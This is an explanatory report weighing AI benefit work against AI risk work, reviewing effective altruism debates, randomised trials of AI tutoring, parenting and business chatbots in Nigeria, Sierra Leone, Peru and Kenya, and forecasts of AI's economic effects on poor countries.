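# AI's benefits for poverty, medicine and farm animals, and how they bear on work to reduce AI risk

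## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the incomes of the world's poorest people, the speed of medical research and the treatment of farm animals. Donors have mostly treated these as separate causes because people with different values tend to choose different ones. Some researchers also think that AI could kill everyone, possibly within a decade. For these reasons, several philosophers, donors and career advisers argue that AI should be nearly everyone's top cause, whatever they care about most.

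The argument matters to anyone with money or years of work to give who must decide whether to prioritize AI and, if so, which kind of AI work to support. AI benefit work means trying to make AI help people or animals who would otherwise gain little from it, for example by adapting a tutoring program for rural schools and testing it there. AI risk work means trying to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, through technical research, policy or security. The two compete for some of the same money and people, and a good case for one is not necessarily a good case for the other.

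### How the argument arose

The argument took shape on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or effort does the most good and then act on the answer. In *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, the forum users simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) addressed longtermists, who hold that most moral value lies in the far future. They argued that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would either kill everyone, turn out benign without sharing human aims, or help people get more of whatever they value. In their view, no other cause had such large potential gains and losses. When a reader asked what share of longtermists should work on AI, simeon_c answered at least 95%. The two writers ended with a wider claim that AI will soon transform whatever anyone else cares about, so everyone else should work on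 something related to AI too. They gave no argument for this claim, saying that one would have taken much more effort.

They did offer to write about particular causes if readers asked, and Gabriel Mukobi, a longtermist who worked mostly on AI, responded with three examples. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could end poverty or produce tremendous inequality. Chatbots could serve as very cheap therapists. And AI could make alternative proteins (plant-based, fermented or cell-grown substitutes for animal products) much more efficient to produce, which would speed up the switch away from animal farming. The next day a user called jooke objected that "AI could radically change X" is a far weaker claim than "working on AI is the best way to tackle X", and that people in the discussion had defended only the weaker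 claim. simeon_c replied that people can roughly estimate their effect on a cause by measuring their effect on AI. This works only if a person can push AI in a direction that matters for the cause, and if doing so helps more than working on the cause directly, which jooke had objected that nobody had shown.

In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Häberli (2025) drew a more modest conclusion from a similar prediction. He saw effective altruism as split between people who worked on AI safety because they expected transformative AI and people who worked on other causes as if it were not coming. He wanted the second group to ask whether their health and animal projects would still make sense if AI reshaped economies and governments over the next 10 to 15 years, but he said he was not telling everyone to work on AI safety. In a comment, Patrick Hoang, then a first-year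 university student, described how hard it is to plan a career without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. He put the chance at 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2060, and he feared that if he rushed into AI safety and transformative AI came late, he would be left with shallow skills and little experience.

In October 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gave the idea its broadest form in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). He proposed that the movement take on the task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost all mental work.) He thought AI was better understood as a set of predictions with consequences for most causes, and that treating it as one cause among others was a confusion. In global development, for instance, he saw much to gain from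 asking how to structure the transition so that the poor benefit as much as possible. He still kept global health and factory farming on his list of causes, and he suggested that perhaps 15% of people in the movement should for now work mainly on causes outside its traditional ones. Between 2022 and 2025, the recommendation changed much more than the prediction did.

### The argument in premises

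In this report, a worldview is a set of moral and empirical assumptions that determines whose welfare counts and what evidence is enough to act on.

1. AI could greatly change poverty, disease and animal farming.
2. How it changes them depends on what people do now.
3. Extra effort on AI changes these outcomes more than the same effort would elsewhere.
4. Therefore AI is a priority on each worldview that cares about any of these outcomes.

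Most of the discussion in 2022 was about the size of AI's effects, but size alone does not support the conclusion. The interest-rate decisions of large central banks affect hundreds of millions of poor people, yet few donors to anti-poverty charities infer that they should fund research on monetary policy, because their money would barely influence those decisions. The inference also fails when the good outcome would happen without the donor's help. If a company is about to give away a translation app to win users, a donor who pays for the same app adds no benefit.

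The donor in that example has no counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation pays to put a diagnostic program into a country's clinics in 2027, and a company would have done so in 2029. The foundation's impact is two years of better diagnosis, even if clinics use the program for thirty years. To decide whether the grant was wise, the foundation must compare those two years with what it could have achieved by spending the same money on something else, such as vaccination.

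People who choose causes this way often use a framework with three parts, which the forum essay *Evaluation Frameworks* defines as importance (how big the problem is), tractability (whether people can make progress on it) and neglectedness (how much work is already under way). With suitable units the three multiply:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra dollar)

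The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. In the comments on simeon_c and Amber Dawn's post, Gideon Futerman used the framework to object that they had argued only for importance. He gave a made-up example in which a catastrophe from AI is 100 times as likely as one from biology, but 10,000 times harder to make progress on. Other things equal, a unit of effort on AI would then do a hundredth as much good as one on biology. Thomas Kwa answered that differences in tractability of that size are rare, and simeon_c thought a difference large enough to cancel AI's greater importance was unlikely. None of them measured tractability, so the gap Futerman pointed out in the argument remains.

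The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes a fuller case in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, but only for work on AI risk. It argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, that this could transform society very fast, that the transformation would bring risks including extinction, and that work on those risks is tractable but neglected. It considers the work tractable mainly because humans choose how to design and deploy AI. It adds that important work may go undone unless people with other motives do it, because AI companies face pressure to make money and move quickly, while politicians focus on the next election.

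As evidence of neglectedness, 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI (risks of extinction or of an equally permanent loss of human control). That analysis counted only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours itself guesses that the number is a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. The field looks less neglected when measured by money. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* puts starting pay for technical safety researchers at some employers on the order of $1 million a year including shares, and MacAskill thinks that new people would now generally do more good in less crowded areas, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Another forum essay, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, urges caution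 about the criterion itself, since other funders may have avoided a cause because they know something discouraging about it.

### Benefits now and later, with and without a market

"AI" covers very different things in these arguments. Häberli pointed to trials of AI tutors in Nigeria and Ghana and asked, without settling the question, whether they should change how donors think about education. A commenter called Joseph replied with a comparison from the book *AI Snake Oil*, which imagines people who misunderstand one another because their only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle". Häberli answered that a tutoring chatbot and the AI that safety researchers worry about are related, since both may descend from the same language models. But the evidence for their benefits differs. Researchers can test today's chatbot in a randomised trial, assigning pupils by chance to use it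 or go without, so that they can attribute the difference in scores to the chatbot. Nobody can run such a trial of transformative AI, so claims about its benefits rest on forecasts, economic models and analogies with earlier technologies.

The forecasts usually assume a system far more capable than a chatbot. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, one of the best-known optimistic accounts, describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds and sells AI. His reason for nonetheless talking more about risks bears on counterfactual impact. Market forces drive the development of AI and many of its benefits, he writes, and both seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, whereas people's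 actions can greatly change how likely the risks are.

If he is right, donors can add little to a benefit that companies already want to sell. But he says "many (not all)" of the benefits, and AI benefit work aims at the exceptions. A company that develops a diabetes drug will find buyers, but one that builds reading lessons in a minority language for children whose parents live on a few dollars a day may never recover its costs. Farm animals can't pay for better treatment, so a farmer who installs cameras and sensors in a chicken shed has a commercial reason to improve the birds' lives only where that also saves money or satisfies a customer. The table gives examples.

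| | Companies can expect to profit | Companies can expect little profit |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Software that helps office workers write and program | Tutoring and medical advice for people who cannot pay |
| Transformative AI | New drugs for diseases common in rich countries | New drugs for diseases of the poor; a share of AI's wealth for poor countries |

The columns overlap somewhat, because governments sometimes buy what poor people cannot afford, and a product made for rich customers can become cheap enough for everyone. In those cases a donor's impact is getting the product to poor people sooner, which might matter a lot for a medicine and very little for an app.

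### Four worldviews

*Worldview Diversification*, by Coefficient Giving, explains why donors with the same facts choose different causes. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its money among several worldviews because it finds more than one plausible and sees no neutral way to rank them. Its example is animal farming, where donors can disagree about whether animal suffering matters and more data would not settle the disagreement. Work against factory farming could look vastly more cost-effective than global health programmes to a donor who thinks animal suffering matters even a little, but worthless to one who thinks it does not matter at all.

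Coefficient Giving's own four worldviews centre on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. For judging AI it helps to divide the ground a little differently, so that standards of evidence stand apart from the question of whose welfare counts:

- On the strong-evidence worldview, people living now come first, and a donor should act only on good evidence that a programme works, ideally from randomised trials.
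- On the expected-value worldview, the same people count, but a donor multiplies the size of each possible result by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth as much as saving ten for certain.
- On the farm-animal worldview, the suffering of chickens, pigs, fish and other farmed animals counts heavily, and their numbers make it a very large problem.
- On the long-term worldview, what matters most is how a decision affects all the generations that might follow.

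An argument that put AI first on all four worldviews would be valuable, because a donor could then act without settling the moral dispute. But donors who agree on funding AI may still disagree about which projects to fund. The strong-evidence donor might fund a trial of a tutoring program, the farm-animal donor might fund research on alternative proteins, and the long-term donor might fund a team that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. These projects have little in common beyond the technology, and each has to be a better use of money than the best alternative under its own worldview. Coefficient Giving also notes that its reasons for spreading money across areas apply less to small donors, and that those with a firm conviction can sensibly stay within one area.

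Critics outside effective altruism object to the terms of the comparison. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral because hardly anyone opposes survival, but that it draws attention to imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. This objection applies most to the expected-value and long-term worldviews, where a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can outweigh anything a trial could measure. It is a good reason to ask where the probability came from, but it does not show that the probability is negligible.

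### AI risk work and the people it is for

The harms that AI risk work addresses include AI systems that pursue goals against human interests, small groups that use AI to take power, and easier access to biological weapons. Technical researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the damage a badly behaved system could do. People in policy work on laws, international agreements and the rules that companies set for themselves. Security specialists protect powerful models from theft and misuse. simeon_c and Amber Dawn also counted earning a great deal of money, building the effective altruism community and designing interfaces for effective altruism organisations as AI-related careers. Stefan Schubert replied that such jobs can help to reduce AI risk but are not in themselves AI-related. This correction matters when estimating impact, because a community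 builder's effect depends on what the newcomers go on to do.

The value of work to reduce AI risk depends partly on which people count. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future beings counts, including those whose existence depends on our choices. Extinction is terrible on either view because it would kill some eight billion living people. On the impersonal view, the loss of every later generation counts too. Estimates of the probability of extinction vary widely, but even a donor who cares only about the living cannot dismiss AI risk work as a concern only for longtermists.

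The two views differ on how much danger is worth accepting for AI's benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under his person-affecting models, accepting even high probabilities of catastrophe often appears worthwhile. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier writing on the far future helped found longtermism. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in a note in the forum version of his paper, explaining that he left the impersonal analysis for later work.

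The person-affecting view is a poor fit for farm animals. A chicken raised for meat usually lives only weeks, so almost none of the birds that a new law or a cheaper meat substitute could affect are alive when a donor pays for the work, and many would never hatch if the substitute succeeded. Donors who count it as a benefit to spare those birds a bad life already give weight to beings whose existence depends on our choices.

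## Judging trials of AI in schools, farms and cash programmes

Donors with the strong-evidence worldview want to know whether AI already helps poor people and how much help a dollar buys. Researchers have begun to run randomised trials in schools, homes and small businesses. J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials on anti-poverty programmes, warns in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) that few studies have been completed. Some of the results so far are encouraging, but the headline numbers are easy to misread.

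### How to read a trial of an AI service

It helps to check first whom the researchers randomly assigned. If they split the pupils of one school between a chatbot and ordinary lessons, the two groups may share what they learn, which makes the chatbot look less useful than it is. Assigning whole classrooms or villages reduces this problem but makes the result less precise, because pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. It also matters who joined the trial, since a trial of volunteers measures only the tool's effect on volunteers.

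A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group does. Suppose some pupils stay after school to work with a chatbot while the others go home. The difference in their scores reflects the extra hours and the supervising teacher as well as the chatbot. An education ministry choosing between a chatbot and a workbook needs a trial in which the comparison group gets the workbook.

Researchers usually state the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Most trials average this gain over everyone who was offered the tool, including those who never opened it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, and it is the right number for a donor, who pays to offer the tool. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which voluntary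 take-up of new tools is around 5%. If 5% of pupils use an app and each of them gains 0.4 SD, the average gain is 0.02 SD.

Low use is easy to spot from software's usage data, but heavy use doesn't show that anyone is better off. J-PAL's playbook notes that AI in particular produces a wealth of data on messages and hours of use, which cannot show whether learning, health or income improved. Governments have made expensive mistakes with earlier technology. Peru invested about $180 million in laptops for pupils, according to J-PAL's *AI for social good*, and an evaluation ten years later found that pupils with laptops were doing marginally worse than those without.

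### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutoring programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. They chose schools that had computer labs and invited all first-year senior secondary pupils, who are typically 15. About half signed up. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and put 671 in the comparison group, which had its usual classes and nothing extra after school.

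The programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week. Pupils sat in pairs at a computer and practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. A teacher started each session with a prompt written to make the chatbot tutor the pupils instead of giving them answers, and walked around to keep them on task. Pupils attended 72% of the sessions on average, despite power cuts and internet failures.

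Pupils with a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English than the comparison group. Reports often quote a larger figure of 0.31 SD, but that comes from a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, where pupils who had spent six weeks with a chatbot had an obvious advantage. The 0.21 SD gain on the schools' own English exam is more reassuring, because the schools ran that exam independently and it covered much more than the six-week programme.

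The trial's main weakness is that 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of the comparison group never sat the final test. If the absent pupils differed between the two groups, the comparison may be unfair despite the lottery. De Simone and colleagues tried two statistical corrections for this, and the effect stayed positive. The effect also depended heavily on one large school. Without that school, the gain on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and was of borderline statistical significance.

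Even if the gain is real, it is the effect of the whole programme, including the time with teachers. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* states that the chatbot's effect cannot be isolated. The research team thinks the chatbot played a central part, because other tutoring programmes in the region tend to achieve much less, often with smaller groups and more teaching time. This argument is plausible but indirect. A better test would include pupils who spend the same hours with the same teachers but don't use the chatbot.

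A donor would also want to compare the chatbot with older teaching software, which picks the next question according to whether the pupil got the last one right. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial of technology-aided after-school lessons in India, where pupils gained 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months without generative AI. The Nigerian pupils made a similar gain in language in only six weeks, but the trials used different tests in different countries, so comparing them can't show which approach is better. How pupils use a chatbot also matters. J-PAL describes a study in Turkey in which pupils learned less because they used GPT to get quick answers to practice questions.

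### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on educational technology for children who are learning least, avoided the problem of extra teaching time by using the chatbot in ordinary maths lessons. Their trial included 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks pupils questions. Teachers in those classrooms were to use it in two of the four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The other classrooms carried on as usual. Teachers from both groups had attended the same one-day training.

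Google has an interest in the result, and its staff led the writing of the report, *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement* (Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar). As precautions, the team registered the design, naming Fab AI as the evaluator, and had an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

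Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 SD more than the others. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. The estimate is based on the 1,423 pupils who took both the first and the last test. It adjusts for their starting scores, which matters because the Gemini classrooms happened to start somewhat behind in maths. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.216 SD, which chance could explain.

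Use was high in the Gemini classrooms, where 69% of pupils reached the full 12 hours and the average was about 15. Google & Fab AI call this surprising, but teachers put the app in front of pupils during lessons, so pupils did not have to choose to open it. The project also stationed a monitor at every school to charge the tablets and fix technical problems. A ministry that copied the lessons without the monitors might well see less use and smaller gains.

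Pupils who started ahead in maths gained more, with the benefit growing by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting score. On these estimates, a pupil who began one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who began one SD below gained only about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading is part of the reason, but their data give this little support, because pupils' starting reading scores made no detectable difference to how much they benefited.

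Results differed even more between grades. The report's appendix shows a gain of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a small loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7, so I wouldn't rely on the loss.

The average gain in this trial comes entirely from grade 8, so a school that teaches younger pupils has little reason to expect a similar gain.

Novelty may also have helped. Teachers said that children rushed to class and asked for more time in the computer lab, as they might with any new gadget. But interest had not faded by the end. Pupils and Gemini exchanged about 11,800 messages in the second week and 16,900 in the seventh. Nine weeks is too short to show whether the enthusiasm or the learning would last into a second year.

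### From an effect size to a cost per child

Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the result to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress. De Simone and colleagues put the Nigerian gain at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Both gains seem implausibly large for six or eight weeks of learning. The Nigerian numbers show how test results are converted into years of schooling.

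The English gain was 0.238 SD before rounding, and the pilot cost about $48 per pupil:

cost per SD = cost per pupil ÷ gain per pupil = $48 ÷ 0.238 ≈ $200

To turn the gain into years, the researchers divide it by what pupils normally learn in a year. Their answer of 1.5 years implies that a normal year adds only about 0.16 SD:

years of schooling = 0.238 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 1.5

The same effect would be worth 0.6 years in a school system where pupils gained 0.4 SD a year, so "years of learning" sounds most impressive where ordinary schools teach least. The pupils moved from the middle of their group to roughly the 59th percentile, which is a good result for $48, but they did not cover a year and a half of the syllabus in six weeks. De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median education trial in low- and middle-income countries raised scores by 0.10 SD.

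The cost could be lower in a larger programme. The researchers estimate that each additional pupil costs $9, which would bring the cost per SD down to about $40 if the effect held. They note that effects usually shrink as programmes grow, and places without computers, electricity or internet would also have to pay for them.

Their claims about income need more caution. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the gain in English would raise wages by 14%, worth $7,767 to $12,517 over a working life, or 161 to 260 times the cost of the pilot. They had no Nigerian data on how test scores affect wages, so they used Kenyan data. They also assumed that the benefit of about 13 hours of tutoring would last through a 40-year career, though nobody has yet shown that it lasts a year. Their separate estimate of the benefit in quality-adjusted years of schooling falls from 0.9 to 0.3 if the effect lasts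 only one year.

### A parenting chatbot in Peru

*Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* (Fink, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) gives donors a more useful comparison because it reports a trial that tested a chatbot against another service as well as against no added service. The trial enrolled 2,461 mothers with babies aged 3 to 9 months in the rural region of Cajamarca. The researchers randomly assigned whole communities, so that 1,174 families were offered a parenting chatbot, 317 got a visit from a trained health worker every two weeks, and 970 received no added service.

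The chatbot sent weekly suggestions for games and activities suited to the child's age, answered questions and tracked milestones. An AI system selected its advice from material that experts had written. This avoids the risk of invented advice, but it makes the trial weak evidence about newer chatbots that compose their own answers.

Compared with children who had no added service, children in the chatbot group scored 0.11 SD higher on a direct test of development at about two and a half years old, and children who had home visits scored 0.17 SD higher. The chatbot cost $41.40 per child over 18 months, and the visits cost $654.

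| Programme | Cost per child | Average gain | Cost per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: tutoring, full cost of pilot | $48 | 0.24 SD in English | about $200 |
| Nigeria: tutoring, one additional pupil | $9 | 0.24 SD in English | about $40 |
| Peru: parenting chatbot | $41 | 0.11 SD in child development | about $380 |
| Peru: home visits | $654 | 0.17 SD in child development | about $3,850 |

(The last column divides cost by gain. Fink and colleagues give $414 and $4,090 for the two Peruvian programmes, which implies slightly smaller gains than the ones they report.)

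The two programmes in Peru can be compared with each other, but not with the tutoring in Nigeria, because an SD in a teenager's English is not equivalent to an SD in a toddler's development. With $65,400, a donor in Peru could pay for visits to 100 children or the chatbot for about 1,580. The total gain across all the children would be about ten times as large with the chatbot. A parent choosing for one child might still prefer the visits, which had an average gain of 0.17 SD compared with 0.11 for the chatbot, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

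The chatbot did not reach some of the families who needed help most. The team could not connect 166 of the 1,174 families to it, because they had no phone available or the setup failed, and these families were on average considerably poorer and less educated than the rest. The average gain already includes them, so the cost comparison is fair, but a government that replaced home visits with the chatbot would leave them without either. The government could instead keep home visits for the families the chatbot cannot reach.

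### Business advice in Kenya

Test scores matter to a poor family partly because they might lead to higher earnings later. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured earnings directly in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements and gave about half of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The owners could ask it anything, and it replied with three to five practical suggestions. The comparison group received a business training guide so that both groups got some help and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its success, but hardly anyone used the guide.

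These owners were not typical of Kenya's poor. Their median age was 26, and 53% had completed college. They had also completed three rounds of surveys before the trial began, which probably selected for patience and reliability. Nearly all (97%) completed the four follow-up surveys over about two months.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average. After the trial began, monthly profit averaged 25,987 shillings with the adviser and 25,699 without it, a difference of about 1%, according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse. Those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%, but the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss.

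To explain this, the researchers examined the owners' messages and the changes they reported making. Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, but they acted on different ones. Struggling owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which can easily lose money. Successful owners chose ideas that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. An adviser that mixes good and bad suggestions is most useful to people who can already tell them apart.

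In Nigeria, too, pupils with better grades and from better-off homes gained more from the chatbot. This pattern is common, but J-PAL reports that the older adaptive software particularly helps weaker pupils when schools use it alongside ordinary teaching. This may be because such software chooses the next exercise, while a chatbot leaves more of that judgement to the user.

### Farm advice and weather forecasts

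In farming, many steps separate a good prediction from a higher income. An AI weather forecast has to be more accurate than what farmers already have and reach them before they plant. They must then believe it, change what they do, and earn more as a result. Accuracy scores measure only the first of these steps. Results from a single season may also mislead, because weather varies from year to year and a warning of late rain is most useful when the rain really is late.

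Neighbouring farmers talk to each other, so researchers testing a forecast do better to assign it by village than by farm. The comparison group should have whatever forecast is already available, so that the trial measures how much the new one improves on it. Precision Development, an organisation that sends farming advice by phone, lists a 2023 working paper by Cole, Harigaya and Surendra on how farmers in rural India make decisions with probabilistic forecasts, which give the chance of rain instead of a yes or no. Early studies are right to look at decisions, but a donor concerned with poverty also needs to know what happened to harvests and income.

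Crop yields are harder to measure than test scores. Farmers can report their own yields, but if those who got no advice stop answering surveys, the comparison becomes less reliable, as it did in Nigeria. Another study on Precision Development's list estimates yields from satellite images. It finds this less precise than farmers' own reports when everyone keeps answering, but potentially much more precise when one group drops out more than the other.

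### Chatbots for people who receive cash

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households, has piloted chatbots for the people it serves. A pilot can show whether recipients use a chatbot and whether its answers are accurate, but it can't show that the chatbot raises their income, because the cash will probably leave them better off with or without it. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to give the same amount of cash to two randomly chosen groups, offer the chatbot to one, and compare their incomes a year or more later. The Kenyan results are a good reason to run that trial before offering business advice to thousands of recipients, some of whom might lose money by following it.

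A chatbot could be worthwhile for a cash charity even if it had no effect on recipients' earnings. Suppose answering questions by phone costs $10 per household and a chatbot does the job equally well for $4. The charity can then add $6 to each transfer. A donor can check the saving in the charity's accounts and the quality of the answers with a test. J-PAL's playbook lists several administrative uses like this, including predicting which households most need help. Those predictions can be judged against the charity's existing method, mainly by how many poor households each one misses.

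## Estimating what AI growth would do for the poorest

Each programme in those trials reached a few thousand people at most. Economic growth has reduced poverty on a far larger scale. The number of people in extreme poverty (living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries) fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes this mainly to broad-based growth in East and South Asia. If AI brought similar growth to the places that are still poor, it would reduce poverty more than tutoring apps could.

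But the places where the poorest people live have mostly missed out on growth so far. Mahler (2026) finds in *Extreme Poverty* that about half of the world's poor live in eight countries, and that poverty rose over the past decade in five of them: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. He counts 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% of their people by 2050. All but ten of these have conflict, poor economic management or high corruption, and better technology would not obviously fix any of these problems. If countries stay on their current paths, the world's poverty rate will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050. AI therefore has a lot of room to help, but it would have to do so in countries where earlier technologies have done little.

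### How growth could reach a poor household

Growth could reach poor people first through lower prices, especially for expert advice. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI can supply expertise that developing countries lack, such as farming advice. It recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through voice calls and text messages on basic phones. This would be a real gain for a farmer who has never met an agronomist. But very poor families spend much of their money on food, and AI lowers the price of information more readily than the price of food.

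AI could also help poor people produce more. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), adults in poor households are only 6 percentage points less likely to work than other adults, but they earn far less. Raising poor workers' earnings to the level of comparable workers who are not poor could cut poverty by nearly half. In the poorest economies, according to the report, much of the near-term gain will probably come from more productive farms and household businesses.

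So far, people in poor countries mostly use AI for other kinds of work. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses five waves of data on how people use Anthropic's AI models to estimate which occupations save labour costs. In developing economies, a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value. The paper's index of this concentration is close to 1.0 there, compared with an average of 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries. The data cover only one company's products, so they may miss farmers who get advice over the phone from another company's chatbot.

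Exports are a third channel, because a country that sells what AI companies need can profit from AI without using it much. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the top exporters of AI hardware, beat International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, and the outlook worsened for low-income countries with less exposure to AI. None of the four exporters has many people in extreme poverty. Some poorer countries mine minerals that the AI industry needs, but a mine can bring in a lot of money while employing few people.

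The fourth channel is wages. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, argued at Davos in January that AI-driven gains for high earners could spill over to low-wage workers (Fortune, 2026). For example, a programmer whose pay rises might eat out more often, leading restaurants to hire more cooks. But this effect is mostly local, so a richer programmer in Lagos does little for a farmer in northern Nigeria. It also depends on AI leaving plenty of work for people to do. *IMF Warns AI Could Boost Growth Without Raising People's Incomes* (Kalak) describes an IMF study of two scenarios in which AI can do most mental and physical tasks. Output grows faster in both, but workers receive a smaller share of it.

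Finally, countries that grow rich from AI could send money to people who are still poor. Transfers could reach people who have no phone and sell nothing abroad, but governments or companies have to choose to make them.

### Why AI could remove poor countries' main advantage

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make the best-known case that AI could leave poor countries worse off. Countries such as South Korea and China escaped poverty partly by using cheap labour to make goods for richer countries. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI and related automation threaten this route by reducing the need for labour, the resource poor countries have most of.

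As a made-up example, suppose the labour to sew a jacket costs $1 in Bangladesh and $15 in the United States, and shipping costs $1. A US retailer saves $13 by buying from Bangladesh. If a machine can then do the sewing in the United States for $1.50, the Bangladeshi factory must cut its labour cost to $0.50 to compete. Its workers must accept half their former pay or lose the order, even though they work as well as before and jackets have become cheaper to make.

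Korinek and Stiglitz add that the new technologies may need fewer natural resources, which would hurt countries that export raw materials. They also argue that these technologies tend to produce a few dominant companies, most of them in rich countries. A country that gains overall from a new technology can tax the winners and compensate the losers. But if the prices of a poor country's exports fall far enough, the country as a whole loses, and the winners live abroad, where its government cannot tax them. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for changes to international rules as well as better policies at home.

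The argument is strongest for a future in which machines do physical work cheaply. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier model by Alonso and colleagues in which better robots benefit advanced countries and can shrink developing economies, especially when the robots replace unskilled workers. Today's language models threaten office jobs more than sewing jobs. Many of the poorest countries also have few export factories to lose, but they could lose the chance to escape poverty by building them.

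Call centres and other outsourced office services are an early test, because they sell cheap mental work to rich countries. Customer-support agents in the Philippines handled 15% more work on average when they had an AI assistant, according to research cited in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). We can't tell from this result alone whether there will be more jobs or fewer. A company needs about 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87) if the number of customer questions stays the same, but as many as before if lower costs bring in 15% more business.

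The evidence on employment is mixed. The World Bank's development report finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with global connections, which fits the worry about outsourcing. But it finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. These results count against the idea that AI has already destroyed the export-services model. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, since clients may wait for contracts to expire before they replace a supplier with software.

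### How the forecasts divide the gains

Cerutti and colleagues, writing for the IMF, give the clearest estimate of how AI's gains might be split between countries. They estimate each country's productivity gain from three features: how many of its jobs AI could affect, how well its institutions, skills and infrastructure prepare it to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary chips, data and services. They then feed these gains into a model of the world economy.

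In the high-growth scenario, world output after ten years is nearly 4% larger than it would have been without AI. In the low-growth scenario, it is 1.3% larger. The United States gains most, at 5.6% and 1.9% respectively, and advanced economies could gain about twice as much as low-income countries. When the researchers restrict poorer countries' access to AI, the effect on growth is more than three times as large in the US as in low-income countries. Better preparation narrows the gap in the model but doesn't close it.

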